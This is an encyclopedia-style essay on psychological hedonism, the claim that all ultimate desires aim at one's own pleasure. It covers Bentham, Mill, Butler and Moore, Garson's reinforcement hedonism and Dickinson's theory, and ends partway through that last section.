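# Psychological Hedonism: Whether All Human Motivation Aims at Pleasure

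## What psychological hedonism claims

Psychological hedonism is the descriptive claim that people ultimately do everything for their own pleasure or to avoid their own pain. The English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham gave its best-known statement in 1789, but the wider dispute over whether all action is self-interested goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*.

A story about Abraham Lincoln illustrates the disagreement over psychological hedonism. While riding in a coach, Lincoln told a fellow passenger that all men act from selfishness, whether they do good or evil. The passenger was disputing this when they crossed a bridge and heard a sow squealing because her piglets were stuck in the mud. Lincoln had the driver stop, ran back and lifted the piglets onto the bank. When the passenger asked where the selfishness was in that, Lincoln replied that it was the essence of selfishness,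 because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the sow worrying over her piglets.

The story may not be true. The Te Aroha News, a New Zealand paper, printed it in February 1898 as *Lincoln's "Enlightened Self-Interest"*, crediting a Springfield newspaper. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who made much use of it, thought the attribution might be apocryphal (Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*). A contributor to the forum thread *An "out-of-character" moment for Lincoln?* reproduced another version by Charles Zane, a legal associate of Lincoln's. In Zane's version, Lincoln is wearing boots polished for a speech when he drives past a hog stuck in the mud, and he then starts thinking about the loss to its owner, among other things.

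In the story, Lincoln stops a coach to rescue piglets from the mud and says he did it for his own peace of mind. A hedonist takes him at his word. Lincoln wanted the piglets out only because he believed that leaving them there would bother him, and what he wanted for itself was to avoid that feeling. On the rival reading, which Feinberg favours, Lincoln already cared about the animals, and his peace of mind came from getting what he wanted for them. Both readings accept that he rescued the piglets and felt better for it, but they disagree about which desire depends on the other. Suppose the driver had a harmless drug that would quickly erase Lincoln's memory of the animals. If the hedonist is right, the drug would have served Lincoln as well as the rescue did, whereas on the rival reading it would not have given him what he wanted, which was for the piglets to be safe.

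### Ultimate and instrumental desires

Psychological hedonism claims that every person's ultimate desires are all for their own pleasure or for the avoidance of their own pain. The word "ultimate" is important because the theory allows that people also desire other things as means to these ends.

A woman sets her alarm for half past five. She wants it to ring because she wants to catch the 6:40 train; she wants the train because she wants to be at work by eight; she wants that because she wants to keep her job, and the job because she wants the salary. Each of these is an instrumental desire, one she has only because she believes that its object will help her to something else she wants. Doris, Stich and colleagues (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, describe the mechanism as a causal one: a desire joins with a belief about how to satisfy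 it and produces a further desire, which joins with another belief, until the process reaches something the person can simply do, such as pressing a button on a clock. Not every desire can arise this way. If each rested on another, the chain would run on for ever or turn in a circle. So there must be some things that people want for their own sake, and the desires for those things are ultimate desires. (Other writers call them intrinsic or basic.)

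The woman might say that she wants her salary to pay for rent, food, and her son's piano lessons. A hedonist holds that she ultimately wants all of these for her own pleasure or to avoid feeling bad. She wants the flat because she likes being warm, and she wants the lessons because she enjoys hearing her son play or would feel guilty if she refused him. Someone who rejects hedonism can agree about the flat but say that she wants the lessons ultimately because she wants her son's life to go well.

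An ultimate desire need not be strong, and the person need not acknowledge it. Most hedonists rely on unconscious motives at least as much as on conscious ones, so the woman's sincere report that she is thinking only of her son does not by itself contradict them. A desire can also be both ultimate and instrumental, as when someone wants a friend's company both for its own sake and for the lift home. Such a desire still counts as ultimate because it does not depend wholly on another desire.

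Psychological hedonism is a claim about all ultimate desires, so a single exception would refute it. If Thomas takes his heel off another man's gouty toe and wants the man's pain to stop for its own sake, hedonism is false, even if Thomas also wants to avoid a scene and no one ever has such a desire again. But the exception must be a desire. A kind action alone is not enough, because hedonists can explain it as Lincoln did.

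### The other parts of the claim

The words "every person" rule out looser views that are often given the same name. One such view is that people usually pursue their own pleasure, with exceptions when little of it is at stake or a great deal else is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* entry compares this with what the philosopher Gregory Kavka called predominant egoism. An even weaker claim is that the desire for pleasure has some influence on behaviour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hedonism, hardly anyone disputes that claim, and it is not much use to philosophers. Feinberg's definition is stronger than the one used here, since it holds that human beings are incapable, as a matter of psychological law, of any ultimate motive other than the desire for their own pleasure.

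The word "own" matters because people can also desire someone else's pleasure. A father who ultimately wants his daughter to enjoy her childhood wants her pleasure, not his own, so he is a counterexample to psychological hedonism. Whether a desire is for one's own benefit depends on how the person thinks of the beneficiary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* entry gives the example of John, who sees a man with his hair on fire and wants to help him, not realising that he is looking into a mirror. If John ultimately wants to help that man, his desire is about somebody else, even though the burning hair is his own.

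Psychological hedonism would be clearly false if "pleasure" and "pain" meant only bodily sensations, so both terms have to be taken broadly. Pleasure includes relief, amusement and contentment as well as bodily enjoyment, and pain includes guilt, boredom and unease. In many versions of the view, people also weigh pleasure against pain and choose what they think will bring the best balance, which assumes that the two can be compared on a common scale.

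Psychological hedonism concerns what people believe will bring them pleasure or spare them pain, so it allows for mistakes. Someone who steps into a shower expecting it to be warm may find it scalding, but the act still aimed at comfort. The view also does not entail that people always act on their strongest motive, since they may be weak-willed. Bentham made the bolder claim that pleasure and pain determine what people will do, but philosophers now usually discuss the more modest claim about what people want.

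### Claims that hedonism does not make

Psychological hedonism is often confused with ethical hedonism, the view that we *ought* to seek pleasure. Neither view entails the other without further premises. A preacher might believe that his congregation only ever wants pleasure and still urge them to want something better. If human beings can want nothing else, as on Feinberg's stronger definition, he cannot succeed, but the two claims remain distinct. Ancient hedonism was largely ethical. Tilley (2012), in *Hedonism*, uses the term for the normative views of the Cyrenaics and the Epicureans, two Greek schools that prescribed pleasure as the goal of life but disagreed about what it was. Bentham is partly responsible for the confusion, because he asserted both doctrines in the first two sentences of the same book.

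A separate thesis, about well-being, holds that pleasure is the only thing that makes a life go well for the person living it. People could want only pleasure and still be wrong about what is good for them. A theory of well-being is most plausible as a claim about pleasure that people actually have, whereas a theory of motivation has to be about pleasure they expect. Someone may step into a shower because they expect it to be comfortable, even if it turns out not to be.

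Psychological hedonism does not imply that people are selfish, although Lincoln put it that way and Feinberg often does too. Calling someone selfish means criticizing him for putting himself first at other people's expense. Wanting a nap purely for the pleasure of it is not selfish if one has earned it and it inconveniences nobody. A hedonist can also allow that some people take their keenest pleasure in the happiness of others and spend forty years nursing the sick. On this view, their ultimate motive is pleasure, just as a miser's is.

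### Egoism, altruism and pluralism

Psychological hedonism is one form of psychological egoism, the view that every ultimate desire is for one's own good, of whatever kind. Someone who wanted above all to be powerful, or to live to a hundred, and wanted this for himself whether or not he would enjoy it, would fit egoism but be a counterexample to hedonism. Any argument against egoism is therefore also an argument against hedonism, but the reverse need not hold.

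Psychological altruism is the view that some ultimate desires are for the good of other people. Egoism and altruism cannot both be true, but both can be false, because an ultimate desire may concern nobody's good. Disproving hedonism or egoism therefore does not establish altruism. The English philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman whose ultimate desire is for a chimpanzees' tea party to take place in a cathedral. He does not want it for the fun of watching, and he might even provide for it in his will. If such a man exists, egoism is false, but his desire does not show that altruism is true. Doris, Stich and colleagues give other examples, including the desires that great works of art survive, that space exploration continue, and that one do one's moral duty, as well as the desire for revenge, which comes from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler.

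For that reason, the most useful name for hedonism's opponent is pluralism about motives, the view that people have ultimate desires for their own pleasure and also for other things, which may include the welfare of others. Pluralists reject only hedonism's claim that people desire nothing but pleasure for its own sake.

Some desires are hard to classify as either egoistic or altruistic. Suppose I want to be the one who relieves my friend's suffering, and would be put out if somebody else did it first. It is unclear whether that desire is for my good or for hers, and Stich and his co-authors think that cases like this leave both terms somewhat vague. Hedonism avoids this difficulty, since the desire, if it is ultimate, is plainly not a desire for a pleasant experience, but the word "pleasure" is itself vague.

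### Two accounts of pleasure

On one account, all pleasures share a felt quality, the same in a hot bath as in a good joke, and an experience is a pleasure because it has that quality. The philosopher C. D. Broad thought that we cannot define this quality but know it perfectly well by acquaintance. The long-standing objection is that pleasures seem very unlike one another. Fred Feldman describes a man on a beach who enjoys the warmth of the sun and the smell of the salt air, two sensations that, as far as Feldman can tell, feel nothing alike. Defenders of the felt quality reply that the sensations do differ, but that each comes with a further element of pleasantness, which is the same in both. Others, such as Roger Crisp, claim only that pleasures are alike in the general way that red things and blue things are alike in being coloured.

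Alternatively, what pleasures share may be the person's attitude to them. An experience is a pleasure if one likes it or wants it while having it, however it feels. In Chris Heathwood's version, a sensation is a pleasure when the person has it, believes that she has it, and at the same time wants to be having it. The hot shower that the bather wanted beforehand, but did not want once it was on him, was therefore no pleasure. This account easily accommodates the variety of pleasures, but it may count too many experiences as pleasures. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites Mr Bennet in *Pride and Prejudice*, who approves of the shame he feels at having indulged his daughter Lydia. He has a favourable attitude to his shame, but it is not pleasant. A defender might reply that approving of a feeling is not the same as liking it.

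What hedonism implies about people depends on which account of pleasure the hedonist adopts. If pleasure is a felt quality, every chain of wants ends in one recognisable kind of feeling, and Lincoln's peace of mind must share something with the taste of salted peanuts. That is a bold claim, and we can at least imagine finding it false. On the attitude account, Lincoln need only have liked his calm when it came, so far more motives can count as hedonistic. This account also builds desire into the definition of pleasure, which matters for any argument, like Butler's, about whether pleasure depends on prior desires. The word "pleasure" can also be stretched from an experience one likes to the mere fact of getting what one wanted, and then it is unclear whether the hedonist is claiming anything about experience. Feinberg built much of his case on that ambiguity.

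### Who has held the view

Lists of psychological hedonists vary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hedonism includes Epicurus, Bentham, John Stuart Mill, William James, Sigmund Freud and, on one interpretation, Charles Darwin. James's inclusion is surprising, since Feinberg took one of his own illustrations against hedonist reasoning from James's *Principles of Psychology*. The same encyclopedia's entry on egoism lists only two major philosophers who arguably endorsed egoism in general outright, Bentham and Thomas Hobbes, with Mill and Aristotle as disputable additions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism includes Nietzsche among egoism's apparent advocates, though he can hardly have been a hedonist, since he wrote that man does not strive for pleasure and that only the Englishman does. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to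 Altruism* caution that scholars may doubt whether passages of this sort give an author's considered opinion.

Hedonist explanations of motivation were especially prominent in the philosophy, psychology and economics of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and egoism was arguably the dominant view of motivation in the social sciences for much of the twentieth. Most philosophers have opposed both. Butler, David Hume, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Adam Smith all held that people sometimes act from real concern for others. Broad wrote in 1930 that Butler had killed the theory so thoroughly that he sometimes seemed to be flogging a dead horse.

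Psychological hedonism was widely rejected, but versions of it have reappeared. Justin Garson's "reinforcement hedonism" is a thesis about why desires persist, and it leaves open what they aim at. David Williams, in *Darwinian Hedonism and the Epidemic of Unhealthy Behavior* (2019), draws on psychology and neuroscience to defend a version in which one brain pathway handles hedonic motivation. He also allows for a second pathway, of reflective motivation, that falls outside hedonism's scope, which makes him a pluralist on the strict definition.

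## The arguments for hedonism in Bentham, Mill and their successors

Bentham asserted psychological hedonism more than he argued for it. His *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* opens by placing mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", which settle both what people ought to do and what they will do. He adds that anyone who tries to throw off their rule only confirms it. He then writes "enough of metaphor and declamation" and defines the principle of utility, which judges every action by its tendency to increase or reduce happiness. He gives no argument for the psychological claim before moving on to this definition. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Remarks on Bentham's Philosophy* (1833) that Bentham seemed to have taken the grounds of these doctrines largely from earlier philosophers.

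In chapter 10 of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham explains how pleasure and pain move people. He imagines that a fire breaks out in your neighbour's house and you run out of your own. He counts several things as motives: the fire next door, your belief that it will spread, the pain you feel at the thought of being burnt, and the burning itself, which has not happened. Your present pain stands closest to the act, but you feel it only because you expect a worse pain later, so Bentham treats the expected pain as the original link in the chain of causes. He claims that this link is always some pleasure or pain that the person expects the act to produce or prevent.

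### Bentham on benevolence

Bentham did not think that people care only for their own comfort. His list of fourteen kinds of pleasure includes the pleasures of benevolence, which people get from the pleasures they suppose other human beings, animals or God to have. The matching pains of benevolence come from the pains that others seem to suffer, and Lincoln's unease about the sow would be one of them. Bentham calls these pleasures and pains "extra-regarding" because they presuppose a pleasure or pain in somebody else. Only those of malevolence share that class. In a footnote, he classes the pleasures of amity, which come from being on good terms with someone, as self-regarding.

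Bentham calls the motive that corresponds to the pleasures of benevolence "good-will". It leads one man to save a starving stranger and another to lie in court to save an arsonist he pities. Bentham can allow for kindness without giving up strict hedonism. He calls these pleasures "extra-regarding" because of where they come from, but they still belong to the person who feels them.

Some readers doubt that Bentham held the strict view. Francisco Vergara argued in 1998 that Bentham had no such psychological law, and that the historian Élie Halévy had read it into him. Vergara relied partly on the line about metaphor and declamation, which he took to withdraw the claim about the two masters. Mongin and Sigot reply in *Halévy's Bentham Is Bentham* (1999) that Bentham was only moving from a literary introduction to a formal definition, and they quote a work of 1817 in which he calls the maximum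 of his own happiness the "sole actual and ultimate end of each man's conduct". They also argue that Bentham's theory of law needs the psychological claim, since his legislator steers people by attaching pleasures and pains to what they do.

The quotation is better evidence than the argument about law. A legislator could manage if most people responded to fines and prisons most of the time, which is the looser view that Kavka called predominant egoism. But it is hard to read "sole actual and ultimate end" as anything but strict hedonism, given that Bentham analysed happiness as pleasure and freedom from pain. Mongin and Sigot agree with Vergara that Bentham did not think everyone selfish. In Bentham's view, a person who sees someone suffer feels pain by imagining himself in the sufferer's place, and feels a further pain if he could help and does nothing, though these pains are often too weak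 to make him act.

The strict reading also raises the question of why someone who ultimately wants only his own happiness would support a morality that counts everybody's. *The Relation between Jeremy Bentham's Psychological, and his Ethical, Hedonism* (2009) proposes that he would do so because each person has an overwhelming interest in living in a community that punishes harmful conduct, even though he could be punished himself.

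### Mill on desiring a thing and finding it pleasant

Mill's ethical argument in *Utilitarianism* (1863) depends on a psychological claim. He holds that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. To show that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, he therefore has to show that people never desire anything else as an end. He admits that they seem to, since some people want virtue or money for its own sake.

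Mill uses association to explain how people come to desire things like money and virtue for their own sake. Money at first has no more appeal than a heap of glittering pebbles, and people want it for what it will buy. After long associating it with those things, they may come to want the money itself, sometimes more strongly as their wish to spend it fades. Virtue can become an end in the same way. Mill says that people who love virtue like this want it as a part of their happiness and no longer as a means to it.

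Mill then claims, more generally, that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact, and that it is "a physical and metaphysical impossibility" to desire anything except in proportion as the idea of it is pleasant. He also says that this is a question of fact, which people can settle only by practised self-observation and by observing others. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if "desiring" and "finding pleasant" name the same thing, there is nothing for observation to settle.

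It is hard to say whether this makes Mill a psychological hedonist in the strict sense. He says that people can desire virtue for its own sake, which sounds like an ultimate desire for something other than pleasure. But he also says that they desire it because being conscious of having it is a pleasure, or of lacking it a pain, and that otherwise they would not love it. This "because" could mean that pleasure is what they are after, or only that pleasure makes them want virtue. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *happiness desire and will* has a similar paraphrase, which does not settle the matter either. It says that when we want a thing with no further end in view, we want it because we think of it as enjoyable.

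Thirty years earlier, in the *Remarks on Bentham's Philosophy*, Mill had rejected one version of the view, calling it "entirely false" that expected pleasures and pains determine everything people do. A man may refrain from a crime because he fears punishment or remorse, but he may also recoil from the very thought of it, in which case the pain that stops him comes before the act. Mill further complained that Bentham's list of motives left out conscience. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, he came to believe that sympathy and a "desire of perfection" belong to human nature.

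In *Utilitarianism*, Mill also concedes that a person of confirmed virtue acts without any thought of pleasure, and keeps to his purposes even when the pains outweigh the pleasures. He says that the will arises from desire but can later work independently of it, through habit. So Mill did not think that people do everything for pleasure, although he may have thought that they desire nothing else.

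### Every desire is one's own

The simplest argument for hedonism starts from the fact that people act on their own desires.

1. Whenever people act on purpose, some desire of their own moves them.
2. To act on a desire is to try to satisfy it.
3. So whenever people act on purpose, they seek their own satisfaction.
4. Satisfaction is a form of pleasure.
5. So whenever people act on purpose, they seek their own pleasure.

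Butler anticipated this argument in 1726. If we call every desire self-love merely because it belongs to the person who has it, he wrote, then "no creature whatever can possibly act but merely from self-love". He thought this was a point about how we speak. Broad made the objection more exact in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Every impulse belongs to a self, but it does not follow that any impulse has that self's happiness as its object, just as a letter I write need not be about me.

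The argument also uses "satisfaction" in two senses. A desire is satisfied when the person gets what she wanted, which is all the second premise requires. A person is satisfied when she feels content, which is what the fourth premise requires. Williams distinguished "desiring the satisfaction of one's desire" from "desiring one's own satisfaction", and Feinberg made the same point. Either kind of satisfaction can occur without the other. A man who spends three years looking for a particular old car, finds it, and feels flat once it is in his drive has satisfied his desire without feeling content. A woman who stops to hear a brass band in the park may go home contented without having wanted anything of the kind beforehand.

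If Mother Teresa wanted a sick man to recover, she tried to satisfy that desire, but this only means that she tried to bring about his recovery. The first two premises don't show that she was seeking a feeling.

A hedonist could reply that pleasure is getting what one wants, which would make the fourth premise true by definition. The attitude account of pleasure does not support this reply, because it counts only experiences as pleasures, and the recovery of a man in the next bed is not one of Mother Teresa's experiences. Stretching the word "pleasure" to cover his recovery exposes hedonism to the charge that it is empty.

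A related argument appeals to value instead of desire. It holds that people pursue what they regard as most valuable for themselves, that they regard the greatest balance of pleasure over pain as most valuable for themselves, and that they therefore pursue that balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both premises as questionable. The first also assumes much of what the hedonist needs to prove, since a soldier who chooses a painful death to save his comrades does not seem to be pursuing what is most valuable for himself.

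### One ultimate motive is simpler than many

Everyone agrees that people sometimes act for their own pleasure. Hedonists add that the same motive can explain everything else people do. On their account, a man returns a wallet to avoid feeling guilty, works hard to please his boss, and thanks his host to escape disapproval. Even a soldier who sacrifices his life may be moved by a half-second's pleasure in his own heroism. They conclude that if one kind of ultimate motive can explain all this, we should not assume that there are others.

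David Hume objected in 1751 that people who reason like this are led by a love of simplicity, which he called "the source of much false reasoning in philosophy". Simplicity may still count for something. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, in a 1998 book cited by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gave it a limited role in choosing between theories that are otherwise equal. On this view, hedonists can appeal to simplicity only after showing that their explanations fit the evidence as well as the pluralist's do. One can always make up a hedonistic story about the soldier, but this does not show that the story is as plausible as the obvious one, that he wanted his comrades to live.

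The claim that hedonism is the simpler theory is also open to dispute. On the pluralist's account, the man with the wallet ultimately wants its owner to have it back and believes that posting it will return it. On the hedonist's account, he ultimately wants to avoid feeling guilty, believes that he will feel guilty unless the owner gets the wallet back, therefore wants the owner to have it, and believes that posting it will return it. The hedonist needs fewer kinds of ultimate desire but must add a belief like the one about guilt to explain each act of kindness.

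Hedonists can reply that pluralists must also posit the desire to avoid guilt, since everyone has it, and that the further desire pluralists posit needs its own evidence. This is fair, but hedonists need evidence too. They say that a desire for pleasure underlies the man's concern for the owner, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks them to explain what "underlies" means, so that psychologists could tell whether the claim is true.

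### Children learn to care through reward and punishment

Feinberg sets out an argument for egoism based on how children learn morality. Parents praise children for sharing and scold them for hitting. According to the argument, people learn to care about others only through such rewards and punishments, so they learn that caring benefits them, and their concern for others remains a means to getting rewards and avoiding punishments. Mill accepted at least the first part of this argument. He thought that the only way to implant the will to be virtuous was to make a person associate doing right with pleasure and doing wrong with pain.

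One can object to the factual premise. Some children do sometimes need sanctions to make them kind, but the argument requires that everyone's concern for others develop this way. The psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported in 2007 that children as young as 14 months will spontaneously help someone they believe to be in need. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is implausible that children so young have already learned that helping will benefit them.

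This evidence weakens the claim that concern for others always has to come from reward and punishment, but it does not show what the children ultimately wanted. It concerns what they did, and a hedonist can say that they helped because they enjoyed it, or that human beings are born expecting to benefit from helping. Fourteen months is also long enough for a child to have been rewarded with many smiles.

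A better objection is that the conclusion does not follow even if the whole story about upbringing is true. Perhaps infants want only things for themselves, learn that doing their duty brings such things, and in time come to do their duty for its own sake. But then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of egoism, people do sometimes ultimately aim at something other than their own welfare. The soldier wants to save his comrades, even if he came to want this only because saving others was once good for him. Mill's miser is similar, since he first wanted money as a means and now wants it for itself.

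The egoist therefore has to show that people never come to want such things for their own sake. One way would be to show that these desires soon fade once they stop benefiting the person. That would be a real finding, but I doubt it would be enough. A desire to help could need occasional rewards to survive without being a desire for those rewards, just as a plant needs water to survive but does not grow in order to be watered. Garson's reinforcement hedonism and the argument from conditioning both depend on this difference between what sustains a desire and what the desire is for.

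### Pleasure accompanies getting what we want

The last argument is probably the one that makes hedonism tempting to people who have never read Bentham. People are usually pleased when they get what they want and upset when they don't, whether they wanted a meal or a ceasefire. Bentham even had a name, the pain of disappointment, for the pain of suddenly losing an enjoyment one had confidently expected. People also know this about themselves before they act. Hedonists think the natural explanation is that people wanted the pleasure all along.

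But a pluralist expects exactly the same pattern. Suppose that Anna wants her sister's operation to go well. If she ultimately wants relief from worry, she will feel relieved when the surgeon calls with good news. If she ultimately wants her sister to be well, she will feel relieved when the surgeon calls with good news. An observation supports one theory over another only if it is more likely on the first theory than on the second, and Anna's relief is about equally likely on both. It would not help to collect ten thousand more cases of the same sort. (Butler went further, and argued that such pleasures depend on people already wanting something else.)

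A case in which a person can get the pleasure without the thing wanted, or the reverse, could help, such as the drug that would have wiped Lincoln's memory of the piglets. If Anna could choose between a false report of success that she would always believe and a true success that she would always believe to be a failure, we would learn something from her choice that we can't learn from her relief.

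A hedonist may reply that Anna foresees her relief, and that a pleasure she foresees must be part of what moves her. Perhaps it is, and pluralists can accept that. The reply shows at most that Anna has two motives, but hedonism requires pleasure to be her only one.

Mill's phrase "in proportion" suggests a more precise version of the argument, on which people want things more strongly the more pleasant they find the idea of them. Hedonists and their critics can both expect this correlation too. The more Anna cares about her sister, the more pleasant she will find the thought of her sister recovering, whether the pleasantness of the thought produces her desire or the desire makes the thought pleasant.

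## Pleasure as the goal, as the appeal of a thought, and as past reinforcement

Mill wrote that people desire a thing in proportion to how pleasant the idea of it is. He might have meant the pleasure they expect from the thing or the pleasure they get from thinking about it. Past pleasure could also have strengthened the desires people now have. In all three cases, people could be said to act "because of" pleasure, but pleasure is their goal only when they act to get pleasure they expect.

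Nadia visits her friend Tom in hospital every Tuesday evening. If pleasure is her goal, she goes because she expects to enjoy his company or to escape the guilt of staying at home, and she wants Tom to cheer up only as a means to feeling better herself. If the appeal of the thought moves her, she pictures Tom looking up as she walks onto the ward, and the pleasure of picturing it leads her to go. If past reinforcement explains the visit, earlier Tuesdays left her happy, and this strengthened her desire to cheer Tom up. That desire can now move her even if she expects no pleasure this evening and feels none as she sets out.

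These explanations predict different things. Suppose a nurse phones to say that Tom is in a bad mood, and Nadia becomes convinced that the visit will be miserable and that she won't feel guilty if she stays home. If pleasure is her goal, she should lose interest at once. If the pleasant picture moves her, the call will stop her only so far as it spoils the picture. If past visits have strengthened her desire, she will still want to go, and the desire may fade only after several miserable visits.

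### Where the distinction comes from

The psychologist William McDougall, who thought that striving towards goals was basic to mental life, set out all three views in a supplementary chapter of *An Introduction to Social Psychology*. The traditional view is that people act to gain pleasure or avoid pain that they foresee. He used "hedonism of the present" for the view that the pleasure or pain of the moment prompts all action. He used "hedonism of the past" for the theory of the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Leonard Troland that the pleasure accompanying an activity "stamps in" that activity, by changing the brain so that similar activity becomes more likely in similar conditions, and that pain does the opposite.

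It is not certain who first drew the threefold distinction. In *On Pleasure, Emotion, and Striving*, the German psychologist Karl Duncker (1941) credits "hedonism of the past" to a 1928 book by Troland, and "hedonism of the present" to McDougall, whose chapter he cites from a 1936 edition. But "hedonism of the past" is an odd phrase without a hedonism of the present or the future to compare it with, so Troland may well have had the whole distinction before McDougall.

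G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), had already distinguished pleasure as the cause of a desire from pleasure as its object. He imagined wanting a glass of port. On his own account, the idea of drinking the port gives him pleasure now, and this pleasure helps to produce the desire. On the hedonist's account, he thinks of a pleasure he doesn't yet have and wants that pleasure. Moore borrowed the philosopher F. H. Bradley's description of the difference as one between "a pleasant thought and the thought of a pleasure". Someone with only a pleasant thought aims at whatever the thought is about. Nadia's picture of Tom looking up is a pleasant thought, and when it moves her, she wants to see Tom.

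Moore also argued that people plainly don't always aim at pleasure alone, but his reasons for this are weaker than the distinction. He said that people are not always conscious of expecting pleasure, but a hedonist who believes in unconscious motives can accept that. He also said that if he wanted nothing but pleasure, his desire might lead him to take wormwood instead of wine, so the wine must be part of what he wants. A hedonist can agree that Moore wants the wine, but as a means to pleasure, because he believes that wine will please him and wormwood will not.

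The distinction is a more serious problem for Mill. Moore thought that Mill's argument rested partly on confusing a pleasant thought with the thought of a pleasure, and Mill's wording supports this reading, since he calls the *idea* of the thing pleasant. Nadia could want each thing exactly as strongly as the idea of it pleases her, as Mill's law requires, without ever aiming at her own pleasure.

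### Whether a present pleasure always moves us

Moore was ready to admit that some present pleasure is among the causes of every desire, though he said he could not vouch for it. McDougall thought the idea partly true, since people do try to prolong pleasant activities and get rid of pain. But he denied that this explains most of what they do, because someone seeking food, knowledge or the relief of another person's suffering is usually already striving when the pleasure or pain arises. The feeling may change the course of the striving without having started it.

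Duncker questioned whether a pleasant thought involves any pleasure at all. He asked a friend whether the image of eating a plateful of strawberries was pleasant, and the friend said that it gave him actual pleasure. Duncker then asked whether he would rather enjoy the image or eat a real plateful. The friend of course preferred the real strawberries, and he still did when asked to imagine the best ones removed, as long as the rest were at all pleasant. Duncker reasoned that if the image gave a small amount of the same pleasure as eating, a splendid image should at some point be preferable to a poor strawberry. Since it never was, he concluded that the pleasantness of the image was not a felt pleasure.

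That is one conversation with one friend, and perhaps images of food give very little pleasure. Duncker's other case is better. An explorer dying of thirst in the desert desires water as much as anyone can, and the image of drinking tortures him. Duncker noted that an opponent could say the misery of thirst outweighs the pleasure of the image. He thought that in desire we imagine ourselves in a situation we know we are not in, and that the pleasantness belongs to that imagined situation. He distinguished this from the joy of looking forward to something, which is a real pleasure but depends on being fairly sure of getting the thing. Nadia, with her coat on and the bus on its way, may enjoy thinking of the ward. If snow has stopped the buses, the same thought may hurt, and she may want to be there all the more.

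If Duncker is right, a thought can strongly attract someone while making him miserable, which is a serious problem for hedonism of the present. A hedonist could reply that people are drawn to whatever they *imagine* as pleasant. That is closer to the traditional view, but it leaves open whether they want the thing or the pleasure.

### Inferential and reinforcement hedonism

Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, finds a similar ambiguity in Bentham's line about the two sovereign masters. Suppose Nadia wants Tom to recover. Bentham might mean that she must believe Tom's recovery will bring her pleasure. Or he might mean only that her desire is in fact accompanied by pleasure and persists for that reason.

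Garson calls the traditional view inferential hedonism. It holds that a person wants anything other than her own pleasure only because she believes that getting it will promote her pleasure. Usually the belief is about causes, as when Nadia thinks that seeing Tom well will make her happy, but it can also be about what happiness consists in, as when someone regards health as part of being happy. The view is called inferential because in both cases the person has in effect reasoned from a desire and a belief to a new desire.

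Reinforcement hedonism is the view that ultimate desires can be for anything, including another person's welfare, but that people keep them only because of their association with pleasure. The person needn't know about the association. If Nadia's wish for Tom's recovery stopped being associated with pleasure, Garson's view implies that she would soon lose it. The view does not cover instrumental desires. Nadia wants to catch the number 9 bus because she believes it goes to the hospital, and she will keep wanting to catch it as long as she believes this, even if the ride is dreary.

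Inferential hedonism is therefore a theory of what ultimate desires are about, while reinforcement hedonism is a theory of the mechanism that keeps them. This distinction also matters in disputes over whether AI systems trained on reward will come to want reward. Garson compares the reinforcement mechanism to natural selection. A person has a stock of ultimate desires, some perhaps inborn, and those that go with pleasure survive while the others die out. He got the idea from the philosopher Hugh LaFollette, who remarked in 1988 that people tend to do less of an activity that doesn't ultimately satisfy them.

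Garson's view also differs from the theory of Thorndike and Troland, who thought that pleasure strengthens *activities*. If past pleasure had only strengthened Nadia's Tuesday trips, it would have left her with a habit of going to the ward. A strengthened desire to cheer Tom up can also lead her to do things she has never done before, such as posting him a book or ringing his brother.

According to Garson, a person may get pleasure from satisfying a desire or just from imagining it satisfied. He needs the second possibility to explain why some desires last for decades without being satisfied. His example is a monk who has a lifelong ultimate desire for sex but never acts on it. Contemplating sex gives the monk pleasure, and Garson thinks this pleasure reinforces the desire much as having sex would.

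Someone may long for revenge and enjoy imagining it while knowing that he probably won't enjoy taking it. An inferential hedonist has to find some other pleasure that the person expects from the act, or some pain that he hopes to end by it. A reinforcement hedonist doesn't have to, because the person's enjoyment of the fantasy keeps the desire going.

Garson's account relies on pleasant thoughts, so Duncker's doubt applies to it too. It requires the monk to feel real pleasure when he thinks of what he has given up. But a widower may want his wife back for thirty years and find the thought painful every time. Duncker describes a milder version, wistfulness, in which someone feels sorrow over a delight he can never have, and the more delightful he imagines it to be, the greater his sorrow. Garson could reply that the widower must also daydream that she is back, and Duncker agrees that daydreams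 can give actual pleasure. Perhaps every lasting desire has some such pleasure behind it, but showing that would take a good deal of evidence.

### Between Bentham and Butler

Garson thinks it a strength of reinforcement hedonism that both sides of the old dispute can accept it. Butler thought that people desire external things, and that pleasure comes from getting them. A reinforcement hedonist can agree, because the view doesn't require anyone to want pleasure. A reinforcement hedonist can also agree with Bentham that pleasure and pain govern everything people do, because no ultimate desire, however noble, would last without them.

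Garson's account fits Butler well, but it fits Bentham only if we read just his opening lines. Bentham's example of the burning house and his 1817 remark about each man's ultimate end both concern what people aim at. His metaphor could be true in Garson's sense, but he probably did not mean it that way.

### Dickinson's theory and the thirsty rat

Garson's main empirical support comes from the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson, who thinks that two systems govern behaviour. One uses goals and beliefs about how to reach them. The other consists of fixed action patterns, conditioned associations and habits, and it generally responds to the body's needs. A creature that can represent goals can adopt ones that harm it. According to Dickinson's "hedonic interface theory", conscious pleasure and pain connect the two systems. When an animal encounters the thing it was pursuing, its bodily state produces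 a good or bad feeling, which raises or lowers the value it places on that thing as a goal.

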